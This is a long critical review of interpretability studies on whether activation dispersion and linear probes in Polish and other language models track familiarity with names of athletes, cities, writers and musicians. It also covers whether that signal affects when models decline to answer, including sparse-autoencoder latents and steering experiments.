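Brzezinka separated the two explanations by asking about writers and cities with the same words, *Co wiesz o …?* ("What do you know about …?"). A probe fitted to writers then scored 0.999 or higher on cities in all four models. The earlier difficulty in transferring to cities therefore came from the wording of the question.

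Transfer in the other direction remained worse. With the same wording, a probe fitted to cities and applied to writers scored 0.978 in the 1.5B model, 0.918 in the 4.5B model, 0.825 in Minitron-7B and 0.816 in the 11B model. Brzezinka suggests that the activations for cities vary less, so a probe fitted to them would transfer poorly to other categories. Many different sets of weights can separate two tight clusters, and most of them may not work for writers. He has not tested this explanation.

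He claims more than this in his abstract, where he attributes the only large drops to the wording. But the two lowest scores came from probes fitted to cities, and that direction stayed weak after he matched the wording. He also didn't repeat the test with athletes or musicians, the categories in which those scores occurred. The wording may explain part of those drops but is unlikely to explain all of them.

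Although the probe succeeds across categories, the attention heads that best separate famous from invented names vary by category. Brzezinka ranked the heads by how well the spread of their attention separated the two kinds of name. In each model, only one or two heads made the top 20 for all four categories, out of 384 heads in the 1.5B model and 1,600 in the 11B model. The rankings for different categories had an average correlation of 0.27 in the smallest model and 0.56 in the largest, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones.

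In the follow-up, Brzezinka changed the language of the question but kept the names, so that *Kim jest Robert Lewandowski?* became "Who is Robert Lewandowski?" Probes fitted on one language and tested on the other kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC, but this test reused the names from fitting, which made it easier. With new names, probes on the four Bielik models still kept 98% to 100%, but those on the two Gemma-4 models kept only 74% to 93%.

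### Gemma-4 and the Polish names

The Bielik models were trained on a lot of Polish text, so their results might not carry over to other model families. Brzezinka therefore ran the same test on Gemma-4-E4B and Gemma-4-12B, which are similar in size to the 4.5B and 11B Bielik models but have no particular focus on Polish. He kept the names and the Polish questions unchanged.

Dispersion separated famous from invented names with an average score across the four categories of 0.83 in the smaller Gemma model and 0.91 in the larger one. The probe scored 0.85 and 0.91. Transfer between categories was also much weaker than in Bielik, averaging 0.74 and 0.77.

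The averages combine categories with very different scores. Dispersion scored 0.92 to 1.00 for cities and writers, about as well as in Bielik, but only 0.66 to 0.87 for athletes and musicians. The lowest of these scores is below the floors that Brzezinka found for Bielik, so it may be no better than chance. Brzezinka says the athletes and musicians are the names on his list whose fame is most confined to Poland. If many of these names were rare in Gemma-4's training data, a measure of familiarity should separate them less well from invented ones.

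This explanation is reasonable, but part of Brzezinka's evidence for it is weak. He notes that the two Gemma models gave consistently correct answers about only 3 and 7 of the 42 famous athletes. The smallest Bielik model did so for none of them, yet dispersion still separated the famous athletes from the invented ones at 0.946. A low number of correct answers therefore doesn't show that the names are unfamiliar to a model. Counts of how often the names occur in Gemma-4's training text would be better evidence.

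The follow-up provides some support by ruling out another explanation, that Gemma-4 recognised the names but had trouble with the Polish questions. If that were true, asking in English should have raised its scores. When Brzezinka tried this, the probe's average scores were slightly lower, by between 0.001 and 0.034, so the problem seems to be the names rather than the language of the questions.

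### Real names that are not famous

Comparing household names with invented people is about the easiest version of this test. The follow-up also includes real people whose Wikipedia pages almost nobody visits. Brzezinka tested the largest model of each family on 240 of the real names, spread evenly over the range of page views, and 80 invented ones.

| Model | Dispersion | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
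| Bielik-11B | 0.746 | 0.934 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.707 | 0.903 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.666 | 0.859 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.657 | 0.871 |

When the real names were all famous, dispersion in Bielik-11B scored at least 0.951 in every category. The lower score of 0.746 here doesn't necessarily mean that dispersion fails to measure familiarity, because a model may have seen so little about an obscure musician that he is nearly as unfamiliar as an invented one. In practice, high dispersion may indicate that a name is unfamiliar, but it is poor evidence that the person doesn't exist.

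The probe lost much less on the same obscure names. Brzezinka had trained it on other real and invented names from the same collection. The probe may have detected weaker signs of familiarity than dispersion can, or it may have learned something about how invented names look, such as unusual letter sequences.

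## Is the signal familiarity, or only the look of the name?

The near-perfect scores for famous names have another possible explanation. *Lewandowicz* is a rare string of letters, and a rare string may disturb a model's activations regardless of what the model has learned about the person. A measure of that disturbance would separate Lewandowski from Lewandowicz by spelling alone.

Word frequency alone can affect the spread of activity. In *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models*, Saphra and Lopez (2019) trained an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads text one word at a time, on English Wikipedia. They measured how concentrated its activations were after each word, using a ratio that, like the IPR, is highest when a single unit carries all the activity. Activations tended to be more concentrated after words that were frequent in the training text. The Bielik conjecture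 predicts the same pattern for familiar names, but missing facts about people can't explain this result, because Saphra and Lopez studied general vocabulary and removed every word that occurred fewer than 100 times.

Measuring at the prompt point, as Brzezinka did, reduces this problem, though perhaps by less than he hoped. According to *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019), rare tokens generally affect a model's representations of other tokens more than frequent ones do, and in language models this influence was extreme at every layer. A rare surname could therefore still affect the last token of the question. The effect may be weaker in Bielik, since the extreme influence disappeared in models trained with input tokens randomly dropped.

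The rarity of the output tokens could also matter. At the prompt point, the model is predicting the first token of its answer, which may be the start of the name. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) identifies neurons in the last MLP layer that have an unusually large effect on predictions of rare tokens. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which reviews this work, describes these neurons as scattered through the network rather than grouped in a module. An unusual name at the start of the answer might therefore make the activity more spread out. This is a less likely cause of the Bielik results, because Brzezinka found his best layers well before the last one.

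### Token counts and obscure names

Brzezinka checked for such effects in the Bielik study. He measured how well the number of tokens in a name alone separates famous from invented athletes. He also compared the 42 obscure but real athletes with each of the other two groups, again using the better dispersion measure at its best layer.

| Bielik model | Token count: famous vs invented | Dispersion: famous vs invented | Dispersion: famous vs obscure | Dispersion: obscure vs invented |
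|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.681 | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.699 |
| 4.5B | 0.681 | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.741 |
| Minitron-7B | 0.612 | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| 11B | 0.612 | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.806 |

A tokenizer usually splits an unusual surname into more pieces, so token count is a natural check. It separated the athletes slightly, but far less well than dispersion did. In the other three categories token count scored only 0.49 to 0.64, while dispersion did as well as it had with the athletes. Name length therefore can't explain the headline result, though a name of ordinary length can still look odd.

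Dispersion separated the famous athletes from the obscure ones almost perfectly, although the obscure athletes have real Polish names. A measure that only picked out odd invented strings could not have done this. Brzezinka found the same in Gemma-4, where dispersion averaged 0.90 and 0.95 in the two models for separating famous names from obscure ones, and 0.83 and 0.91 for separating famous names from invented ones. If the signal came from the oddness of invented names, those names should have been easier to separate from famous names than the obscure ones were.

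The comparison between obscure and invented athletes is less favourable. The models should know next to nothing about either group, so a pure measure of familiarity would score about 0.5. Dispersion scored 0.699 to 0.824. Choosing the best layer accounts for some of this, since shuffled labels reach about 0.70 in one case out of twenty. The smallest model's score is therefore no better than chance and the 4.5B model's is only slightly better, but the other two exceed that threshold by about 0.1. The linear probe scored 0.819 to 0.913, also well above its own shuffled-label threshold.

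The activations differ between obscure and invented names, at least in the larger models. The cause might be spelling, or the models might have learned a little about the obscure athletes during training. Brzezinka's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Famous names may have commoner parts

Brzezinka treats the range from 0.70 to 0.82 as an upper limit on how much the look of the names contributes to the headline score. That limit holds if famous and obscure names look alike, but famous names may contain more common parts. Ewa Swoboda's surname, for instance, is also an ordinary Polish word meaning "freedom". Fame also makes a surname more common in text, because articles about an athlete repeat it.

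Suppose a score depends only on how common the parts of a name are. Three famous athletes get 9, 8 and 7, three obscure ones get 4, 3 and 2, and three invented ones get 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5. The AUROC is then 1.0 for famous names against either obscure or invented ones. The obscure name scores higher than the invented one in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC for obscure against invented names is 0.67.

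This is close to the pattern in the table, yet the score uses no knowledge of any athlete. In this example, the look of the names explains all of the headline result, even though the comparison meant to limit its contribution gives only 0.67. The controls therefore suggest that the oddness of the invented names isn't the main cause, but the cause could still be that the famous names are made of common strings.

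One way to test this would be to recombine the parts of famous names, for example as "Robert Swoboda". Such names should look familiar if dispersion depends on how common the parts are, and invented if it depends on the person. *PhantomBench* (2026) creates its non-existent entities in a similar way, by taking two- and three-word patterns that are frequent in real terms and joining them to other words, as in "Methods in Intelligent Human". A real person might have one of the recombined names, so each would need checking. Brzezinka has not run this test, and in the follow-up he lists the frequency of name parts among the things he did not control.

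### A harder list and a classifier that sees only letters

The follow-up's list of names is a harder test. Brzezinka collected athletes, cities, writers and musicians from Wikidata, a public database, keeping only those with a Polish connection and an article on Polish Wikipedia. He sorted each category into ten bands by page views over twelve months and drew 30 names from each band. The names range from celebrities to people whose articles had no views.

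He added 60 invented names per category, with token counts matched to those of the real names. Token count alone then scored between 0.49 and 0.52 overall, which is no better than guessing.

Dispersion scored at most 0.746 on a subset of this list, and the probe at least 0.859. Brzezinka also tried classifiers that used only the text of the name, without a language model. The best one relied on short runs of letters, such as the *wicz* in Lewandowicz, and reached 0.786.

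| Model | Dispersion minus letters-only score | Probe minus letters-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | −0.040 | +0.148 |
| PLLuM-12B | −0.079 | +0.117 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.120 | +0.073 |
| Gemma-4-12B | −0.129 | +0.085 |

In all four models, dispersion was worse than the spelling of the name at predicting whether a person on this list exists, although the gap for Bielik-11B is small enough to be chance.

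This weakens the first study's main result. Brzezinka's only check on the appearance of the names themselves was token count, which can miss most of the information in their spelling. In the follow-up, no measure of length scored above 0.61, while runs of letters reached 0.786. He also did not report a letters-only score for the original names, so it is unknown how much of the 0.946 to 0.984 a classifier could achieve from the letters of those 84 athletes' names. It might score higher than 0.786 if famous surnames are distinctive, or lower because there are so few names to learn from.

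The low scores don't show that dispersion measures spelling. The letters-only classifier learned from labelled names which letter sequences matter, whereas dispersion is a fixed formula for which Brzezinka chose only the measure and the layer. A detector of odd strings should do about as well whether the real people are famous or obscure, since both have real Polish names. But dispersion did much worse once most of the real people were obscure, as expected if it measures familiarity or how common the parts of a name are.

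Matching the token counts more closely probably explains little of the fall, because the original cities were already well matched and dispersion scored at least 0.991 on them. The choice of layer may explain some of it. In the follow-up, Brzezinka chose the layer that best separated the most popular tenth of the real names from the invented ones, which may not be the best layer for obscure names.

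### How much of the probe's score comes from spelling?

The probe's scores are above 0.786, and Brzezinka concludes that the look of the name does not explain them. In his limitations, he more cautiously describes the probe as "above but not fully independent of surface form". This description is better supported, since the probe may combine spelling with something else.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) addresses the same problem for probes that predict wrong answers. Such a probe can succeed using only information about the question. For example, if a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe that only detects the subject will predict many of its mistakes. Seo, Lee and Yeo estimate how well a predictor could do from the question alone and subtract this from the probe's performance. They attribute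 the remainder to information about the model itself.

The last column of the table applies the same subtraction to the probe, leaving 0.07 to 0.15 for information that the letters don't provide. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the two sources of information add up. If the probe makes little use of the letters, more of its score comes from the model's training. Seo and colleagues also warn that predictors relying on features of the question tend to fail on other datasets. A probe that had learned patterns in Brzezinka's invented names would have the same weakness, since names that users misspell or misremember may look quite different.

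Testing the probe on the names that the letters-only classifier gets wrong would be more revealing. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) breaks down its probe's results this way for a different task, deciding whether two names refer to the same entity. Overall, that probe did no better than a baseline that compared only the spelling. It was right at least 97% of the time when the baseline was right, but at most 25% of the time when the baseline was wrong, so its answers mostly followed the spelling. Brzezinka's probe beats its baseline, so it probably relies on more than spelling, but he doesn't report this breakdown.

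### Do popular names score higher?

Another test uses only the real names. If dispersion or the probe measures familiarity, its score should rise with a name's popularity. Brzezinka measured this with Spearman's rank correlation between each score and page views. The table shows the range of correlations across the models in each family, with each model's correlation averaged over the four categories.

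| Family | Models | Dispersion | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 4 | 0.367 to 0.434 | 0.351 to 0.567 |
| PLLuM | 3 | −0.002 to 0.280 | 0.277 to 0.359 |
| Gemma-4 | 2 | 0.111 to 0.189 | 0.092 to 0.093 |
| Qwen3 | 3 | 0.039 to 0.164 | −0.005 to 0.111 |

Popularity is clearly related to both scores in Bielik, and to the probe score in all three PLLuM models. There is little relation in Gemma-4 or Qwen3, even though their probes separate real from invented names quite well. Those probes may detect that a name is real but not how well known it is. This could happen if the signal is based on spelling, but also if each name appeared a few times in the training data and the model learned little about which ones are famous in Poland.

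The dispersion figures are somewhat too favourable because of how the layer was chosen. In a layer that separates the most popular names from the invented ones, the score is also likely to rise with popularity, so choosing a layer for that separation tends to raise the correlation too. Across the 48 combinations of model and category, layers that separated the two groups better also tended to give higher correlations. Brzezinka calls this a mild bias and considers the probe exempt, because he scored each name with a probe that had not been fitted to it. But the probe was trained on the three most popular bands and the invented names, so its measure of familiarity is also tied to popularity.

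Page views are also an imperfect stand-in for how often a name appears in training text. They cover a recent year, after the models' training data ended, and they reflect other factors, such as article length. This may lower all the correlations, but it affects every family equally, so it does not explain why the correlations differ between families.

### The effect of Polish training

The names are spelled the same for every model, so the difference between families must come from the models. The obvious candidate is Polish training text. Brzezinka found that the average correlation was higher in the seven Bielik and PLLuM models than in the other five, by 0.315 for the probe and 0.179 for dispersion. For the probe, no other division of the twelve models into groups of seven and five gives a larger gap.

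That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because models in the same family share much of their training and so are not independent. He acknowledges that the comparison is closer to one of four families than of twelve models. Four families can be divided into two labelled pairs in only six ways, so even a perfect result across families would happen by chance one time in six.

PLLuM provides a better comparison. Its developers made the 8B and 12B models by further training existing models on Polish text, so Brzezinka could run the same test on the original models.

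| Starting model and its Polish-trained descendant | Dispersion before | Dispersion after | Probe before | Probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, PLLuM-8B | 0.057 | 0.280 | 0.193 | 0.359 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B, PLLuM-12B | 0.179 | 0.273 | 0.102 | 0.277 |

The correlation with popularity rose in both pairs and on both measures. Each descendant has the same architecture, size and tokenizer as its starting model, so it splits every name into the same tokens. If rare strings disturbed activations regardless of what a model had learned, further training should have changed the correlation little. The increase is the best evidence in either preprint that the signal depends on what a model was trained on.

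What the models learned is less certain. A model trained on Polish text learns both which people are famous and which surnames are common, and either could raise the correlation. The PLLuM models are also tuned to follow instructions, so the comparison may mix the effects of that tuning with those of the Polish text.

### Changing the question and changing the name

Switching the questions from Polish to English tests whether the signal comes from their wording. Probes transferred almost completely between the languages when distinguishing famous from invented names, and Brzezinka found that they also kept 92% to 100% of their AUROC when distinguishing famous from obscure ones. The Polish wording is therefore not the source of the signal. But the look of the name could still be the source, because the name is identical in both versions and a probe that used only its spelling would also transfer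 well.

The results for names the probe had not seen are more informative, because transfer then fell to as little as 74% in Gemma-4 but not in Bielik. Percentages make such losses look small, because a probe that guesses still has an AUROC of 0.5. If a probe scores 0.9 within one language, 74% of that is 0.67, which is closer to guessing than to 0.9. But Brzezinka used only one wording per language, so the loss could come from the wording rather than the change to English.

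A test that separates the person or place from the string would have to change the name instead, for example by asking about "Cracow" rather than *Kraków*. Brzezinka lists translated names among the tests still needed. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to factual accuracy, comparing how often each form of a name occurs with how often the entity occurs under all its names. For an entity's standard name, the frequency of that form had little relation to accuracy once the entity's total frequency was taken into account, so the model's answers depended more on exposure to the entity than on exposure to the string. For alternative names, the form itself had more effect.

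Researchers could apply the same analysis to dispersion. If dispersion tracks familiarity with the city, a model trained on a lot of text about Kraków should show a similar spread for "Kraków" and "Cracow", even if the second spelling is rare in its training text. If dispersion tracks the string instead, the spread for "Cracow" should be closer to the spread for an invented town's name.

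## Why would recognising a name change the activations, and does the model use the signal?

If the signal reflects training, something inside the model must differ between names it has learned about and names it hasn't. Ferrando and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find such a difference in Gemma 2.

### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in a model's activations are hard to interpret because each one is usually involved in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that makes the activations easier to read. It approximates each residual-stream vector by adding up a few directions from a dictionary, which has many more directions than the vector has numbers. For example, one SAE in *From Noise to Narrative* has 49,152 directions for vectors of 768 numbers.

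The SAEs that Ferrando and colleagues used work in two steps:

1. The encoder multiplies the residual-stream vector x by a matrix and sets every result below a learned threshold to zero. This leaves a long list of numbers, a₁, a₂ and so on, nearly all of which are zero. These are the SAE's latents, and a latent is active when its number is above zero.
2. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own direction and adds up the results, so that x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b, where b is a constant vector.

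Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty for each active latent. The penalty makes the SAE represent each vector with few latents, and many latents each end up responding to one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a tone. These concepts aren't specified in advance, so researchers find out what a latent responds to by checking which texts activate it.

### Latents for known and unknown names

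Ferrando and colleagues searched the SAEs of every layer of Gemma 2 for latents that distinguish names the model recognises from names it doesn't. For each latent, they calculated the share of known names and the share of unknown names that activated it, and used the difference as its score. A latent that is active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85 as a detector of unknown names.

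To find latents that work for any kind of entity, they judged each latent by its worst score across players, films, cities and songs, and excluded any that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the scores rose with depth until about layer 9 and then levelled off.

The best latent for known names is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the best one for unknown names is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" are made of common words, so rare strings of letters can't explain why the latent is active on them. They resemble the recombined names that would be useful for testing the Bielik results, although these few examples are only illustrative.

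Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. Unknown-name latents were active more often on these titles, and known-name latents less often. Since the songs are real, the result doesn't depend on how researchers make up names. However, some titles may have appeared in the training data for other reasons.

### How the latents affect the answer

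A latent might respond to unknown names without influencing what the model does. To test for this influence, Ferrando and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the residual stream during the forward pass. They did this at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message.

Without steering, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined some of 100 questions about unknown entities for lack of knowledge. With the unknown-name direction added, it declined almost all of them, and it also declined to answer about a well-known basketball player. With the known-name direction added, it declined slightly less often than without steering, and it made up an answer about Wilson Brown, the nonexistent player, instead of declining. Steering with ten random latents at the same strength served as a comparison.

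These pushes were about twice as long as the residual-stream vector, so they may have put the model in a state that never occurs normally. In a second experiment, Ferrando and colleagues avoided this problem by editing the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction. The model then declined to answer far less often. This is better evidence that the model ordinarily uses the direction, because the edit removes a signal instead of adding one. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

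The SAEs were trained on activations from the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues therefore suggest that this later training used an existing mechanism for recognising names.

The direction also affects the attention heads that move facts from the name. In Gemma 2 2B, two of these heads, in layers 18 and 20, attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction at the name's last token lowered this attention even when the name was known, and adding the known-name direction raised it. When these heads attend less to the name, fewer facts about it reach the prompt point. The change in attention was subtler in the 9B model.

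Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues describe a related mechanism in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). According to Brzezinka's summary in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), they found circuits that make the model decline to answer by default, and "known answer" features that override this default and can lead to hallucinations when they misfire. By contrast, Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-name direction changed Gemma 2's behaviour much more than the known-name direction did. Different models may rely on the two signals to different degrees.

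### From a few directions to a whole layer

The MLP probably links the latents, which are individual directions in the residual stream, to dispersion, which is a single number for thousands of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the residual stream by its own weights, so a change along one direction raises the activations of some neurons and lowers those of others. At the prompt point, the facts that attention heads have retrieved about a famous name would have the same effect.

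Whether this changes the spread depends on how many neurons respond. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, all with an activation of 1, so the effective number of neurons is 1,000. The table shows what happens when a name raises a few of them to 3.

| Neurons raised to 3 | Effective neurons | Effective neurons after clipping at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 518 | 518 |
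| A different 20 | 518 | 518 |
| 5 | 773 | 1,000 |

Familiarity affects dispersion only if it changes how many neurons share the activity, not just which ones. If a famous name raises the activity of 20 neurons and an invented name raises none, dispersion separates the two names. If the invented name raises a different 20, dispersion is the same for both, but a linear probe could still separate them because it gives each neuron its own weight. If the famous name raises only five neurons and the invented name raises none, clipping removes the difference.

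This may be why the probe did so much better than dispersion on the follow-up's harder list of names. Brzezinka had warned that a global measure could average a signal in a few directions into noise. The strong results for famous names show that this doesn't always happen. For such an easy contrast, the number of active neurons must differ noticeably in at least some layers.

*HalluSAE* (2026) links particular kinds of hallucination, such as confusing one entity with another, to single SAE latents. It reports that these latents generalise better to new kinds of text than statistics of the raw activations do. This result concerns the paper's own detector and does not test dispersion, but it fits the idea that an overall measure loses information that individual latents keep.

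Similarly, only one or two attention heads in each Bielik model rank in the top 20 for all four categories of names. That is more than chance would produce, since the expected number in the smallest model would be about 0.003 if the four rankings were unrelated. But it is too few for a small group of heads to carry the signal in every category. The follow-up found the same in Gemma-4-12B, where two of 768 heads ranked in the top 20 for all four.

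This seems to conflict with Ferrando and colleagues, who found two heads that mattered for every type of entity. But they changed the activations and observed the effect on those heads, while Brzezinka only measured how the spread of each head's attention differed between famous and invented names. Once a few heads have fetched facts about a famous name, the input to every later layer changes, so later heads can attend differently even if they play no part in recognising the name. As Brzezinka points out, a small circuit could therefore produce differences in many heads, and his ranking can't show where that circuit is.

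### Do unfamiliar names produce more spread or less?

Under the Bielik conjecture, activity should be more spread out for unfamiliar names. The published scores can't confirm this because they measure how separable familiar and unfamiliar names are, but not which group has the more spread-out activity.

Brzezinka writes as if the conjecture had been confirmed. He describes high dispersion as a sign of missing entities and recommends sending questions that produce it to a search system. But he doesn't state for any layer which group had the higher dispersion. If it was the known entities at the chosen layer, his recommendation would send questions about a familiar name like Lewandowski to the search system and let the model make up a biography for an unfamiliar one like Lewandowicz.

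In the follow-up, Brzezinka reversed scores where necessary so that a higher score always meant a more familiar name. This makes the detector usable, but finding the right direction requires labelled names, and the follow-up again doesn't report the original direction. Because the same activations give the same scores each time, he could report it simply by publishing the AUROC for each layer without converting it to separability.

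The mechanism that Ferrando and colleagues found also doesn't determine whether unfamiliar names make activations more or less dispersed. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to a famous name and divides the rest equally among eight other tokens. The entropy, which is higher when attention is more spread out, is 0.92 nats. Suppose the head gives an invented name only 20%. If it divides the remaining 80% equally among the other eight tokens, the entropy rises to 2.16. If it gives all of the remainder to one token, the entropy falls to 0.50. Neuron activity could also become more or less dispersed, because having fewer facts to process could make the activity less specialised or reduce the number of active neurons.

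Studies of other kinds of unfamiliar or difficult input have found effects in both directions.

| Study | Input | What was measured | Effect of less familiar or harder input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saphra and Lopez | Rare words | Units of an LSTM | More spread |
| *From Noise to Narrative* | Shuffled text | Active SAE latents | More latents |
| *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* | Harder tasks | Final residual stream | Less spread |

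*From Noise to Narrative* used texts with shuffled word order. Texts with single words shuffled activated up to 81 more latents on average than normal text, with the largest increase at layer 9 of a small language model. Shuffling larger blocks had less effect. This agrees with the conjecture, subject to the earlier reservations about comparing concepts with neurons and incoherent text with unfamiliar names.

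Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*. They measured how concentrated the residual stream is after the last layer, at the last token of the input. Their main measure is the share of the total squared activity in the largest 5% or 10% of the numbers. Like the IPR, it is calculated from each number's share of that total and is higher when activity is more concentrated.

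Jin and colleagues made tasks harder in several ways, and each made the activity more concentrated. They used mathematics problems of increasing difficulty, multiple-choice questions with 10, 15 or 20 options, passages that contradicted what the model had learned, and longer texts. Across five levels of mathematics problems, the correlation between difficulty and concentration was above 0.89. They describe the effect as noisy for individual questions but consistent across datasets.

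Jin and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. To test this explanation, they trained small models on artificial facts and the rules connecting them. In the largest model, the top 5% of activations held 29.6% of the activity for facts the model could have memorised and 30.1% for rule combinations unlike those in training. Accuracy differed far more, at 81% for the first group and 38% for the second. The smaller models showed no clear pattern. During training, activity first became more concentrated and then spread out again as the model mastered the material. They conclude that models develop widely distributed activity for familiar patterns, which is nearly the reverse of the Bielik conjecture.

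This doesn't refute the conjecture, because the Bielik signal is in the MLP neurons, often around the middle of the network, while Jin and colleagues measured the residual stream at the end. They found weaker and less consistent effects in the intermediate layers. Their tasks were also harder in ways unrelated to names. For example, adding options to a question makes it longer without making its subject less familiar. But the study shows that one can't assume unfamiliar input produces more spread. Whether spread increases or decreases has to be measured at the layer and token where the detector will operate.

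### Do models decline when they don't recognise a name?

The Bielik models almost never refuse or hedge when asked about athletes. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers, five for each of the 126 names from each of the four models. Another language model sorted them into direct answers, refusals and hedged answers, and found two refusals and one hedged answer. Both refusals came from the 11B model, one about an obscure athlete and one about an invented one. The hedged answer came from Minitron-7B.

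Two thirds of these answers (1,680) were about obscure or invented athletes. The models answered directly in at least 99.8% of these cases, although their activations separated famous from invented names almost perfectly. A signal that researchers can read from the activations therefore does not necessarily affect what the model writes.

The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged the models from declining. Brzezinka didn't try the questions without it, or tell the models to say when they were unsure. But he gave the same questions to two Gemma-4 models, and the larger one often declined. The table shows how many athletes each Gemma model declined to describe in all five answers.

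| Model | Famous | Obscure | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0 of 42 | 0 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 7 of 42 | 28 of 42 | 24 of 42 |

By this count, every Bielik model would score zero in all three groups, because the whole family produced only two refusals. The one-sentence instruction therefore doesn't rule out declining, and Brzezinka attributes the difference to how developers tune the models. That is plausible, since Ferrando and colleagues note that Google's developers included examples that encourage declining when they tuned the earlier Gemma 2. But Gemma-4-E4B never declined consistently, so belonging to the Gemma family doesn't guarantee that a model will do so.

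The follow-up found the same contrast on its larger list of names. A check for common Polish refusal phrases found none in the 1,600 answers from each of Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B. Gemma-4-12B declined in 44% of its answers about real names and 62% of those about invented ones. Among real names, it declined 52% to 64% of the time for people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a general caution about biographies. Gemma's refusals therefore reflect the kind of question as well as its familiarity with the name.

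Familiarity helps explain which famous athletes Gemma-4-12B declined to describe. At a layer Brzezinka had chosen for separating famous from invented names, dispersion separated the declined famous names from the answered ones with an AUROC of 0.955, but only seven names were declined. Among obscure and invented athletes, the AUROC was about 0.6, which may be no better than chance. Activations in later layers predicted refusals in these two groups with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, so refusals probably depend on more than the familiarity signal.

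A model may also fail to report that it doesn't recognise a name when asked directly. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 yes-or-no questions about whether it was sure it knew a given entity, and it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering with the unknown-name direction shifted the answers towards "no", while steering with the known-name direction shifted them only slightly towards "yes".

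### Steering familiarity in Gemma-4-12B

Brzezinka then tested whether changing the familiarity signal changes how often Gemma-4-12B declines to answer. He averaged the residual stream at the prompt point over the famous athletes and subtracted the average over the obscure and invented ones, which gave a direction pointing from unfamiliar to familiar. He added different amounts of this direction at layer 30 while the model responded.

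| Athletes | Change | Declined before | Declined after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Towards unfamiliar | 24% | 100% |
| Obscure and invented | Towards familiar | 73% | 0% |

Adding a vector about 39% as long as the residual-stream vector made the model decline every question about famous athletes. Adding one in the opposite direction, about 13% as long as the residual-stream vector, stopped it declining questions about unfamiliar athletes, and it wrote fluent biographies for all of them. These changes are much smaller than the ones Ferrando and colleagues made in Gemma 2.

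As a control, Brzezinka added three random directions of the same length. None produced a refusal in Polish, but they often made the output incoherent. At the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, every output with a random direction was incoherent, compared with none for the familiarity direction. This shows that adding just any direction of that length doesn't produce the effect, but other meaningful directions might still work, because a random direction is unlikely to correspond to anything the model uses. A better control would be a direction for some unrelated property, such as whether the athlete is a footballer.

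The experiment also doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction to decide whether to decline. Brzezinka added it at every token, including those of the answer, so it may have affected how the model wrote the answer rather than its initial recognition of the name. He also tested the direction on the same athletes he had used to calculate it. In a separate check without steering, a direction calculated from some of the athletes separated the others almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.800 against 0.802, so reusing the athletes was probably a minor problem.

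The direction may also combine familiarity with other properties. The famous athletes differ from the rest in popularity and in the spelling of their names and, unlike the invented athletes, they are real. Any of these differences could be affecting the refusals.

Brzezinka also found a separate direction at layer 44 for declining to answer. Pushing against it reduced refusals about invented athletes from 64% to 31%, but pushing towards it didn't make the model decline questions about famous ones. This suggests that a later stage turns several signals, including familiarity, into a decision. To test whether the model's own familiarity signal feeds into that stage, he could intervene only at the prompt point and use new names. He could also remove the direction, as Ferrando and colleagues did in Gemma 2, and see whether the model declines less often.

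Both steering experiments changed a direction in the residual stream. This may have altered the dispersion of neuron activity as a side effect, but neither experiment tested dispersion itself. The model could be using only the direction to decide whether to answer, even though dispersion would still be useful to an outside observer.

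## Does the spread tell a right answer from a wrong one?

An outside observer would mostly want to know whether a model's answer will be true. Comparing famous athletes with invented ones can't show whether dispersion predicts this, because every biography of an invented athlete is false, and a measure of name familiarity alone would predict those errors. Brzezinka therefore tested whether dispersion separates the athletes a model describes correctly from those it gets wrong among the 42 famous athletes alone, and found no consistent sign that it does.

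### Grading 42 famous athletes

Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, graded each Bielik model's five answers about each athlete twice, once as a strict judge and once as a soft judge. The strict judge had a one-line instruction to decide whether the answer was factually correct. It could fail an answer for being cut off at the 64-token limit, and an answer failed automatically if this judge's verdict was unreadable. The soft judge required the right identity, the right sport and no invented major achievements, but allowed omissions and unfinished sentences.

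Brzezinka used the soft grades for this test. He checked 615 of them by hand on an earlier version of the list and questioned only two. One was for a claim that Ewa Swoboda had won a nonexistent European title, which the soft judge had marked as an error and the strict judge had accepted.

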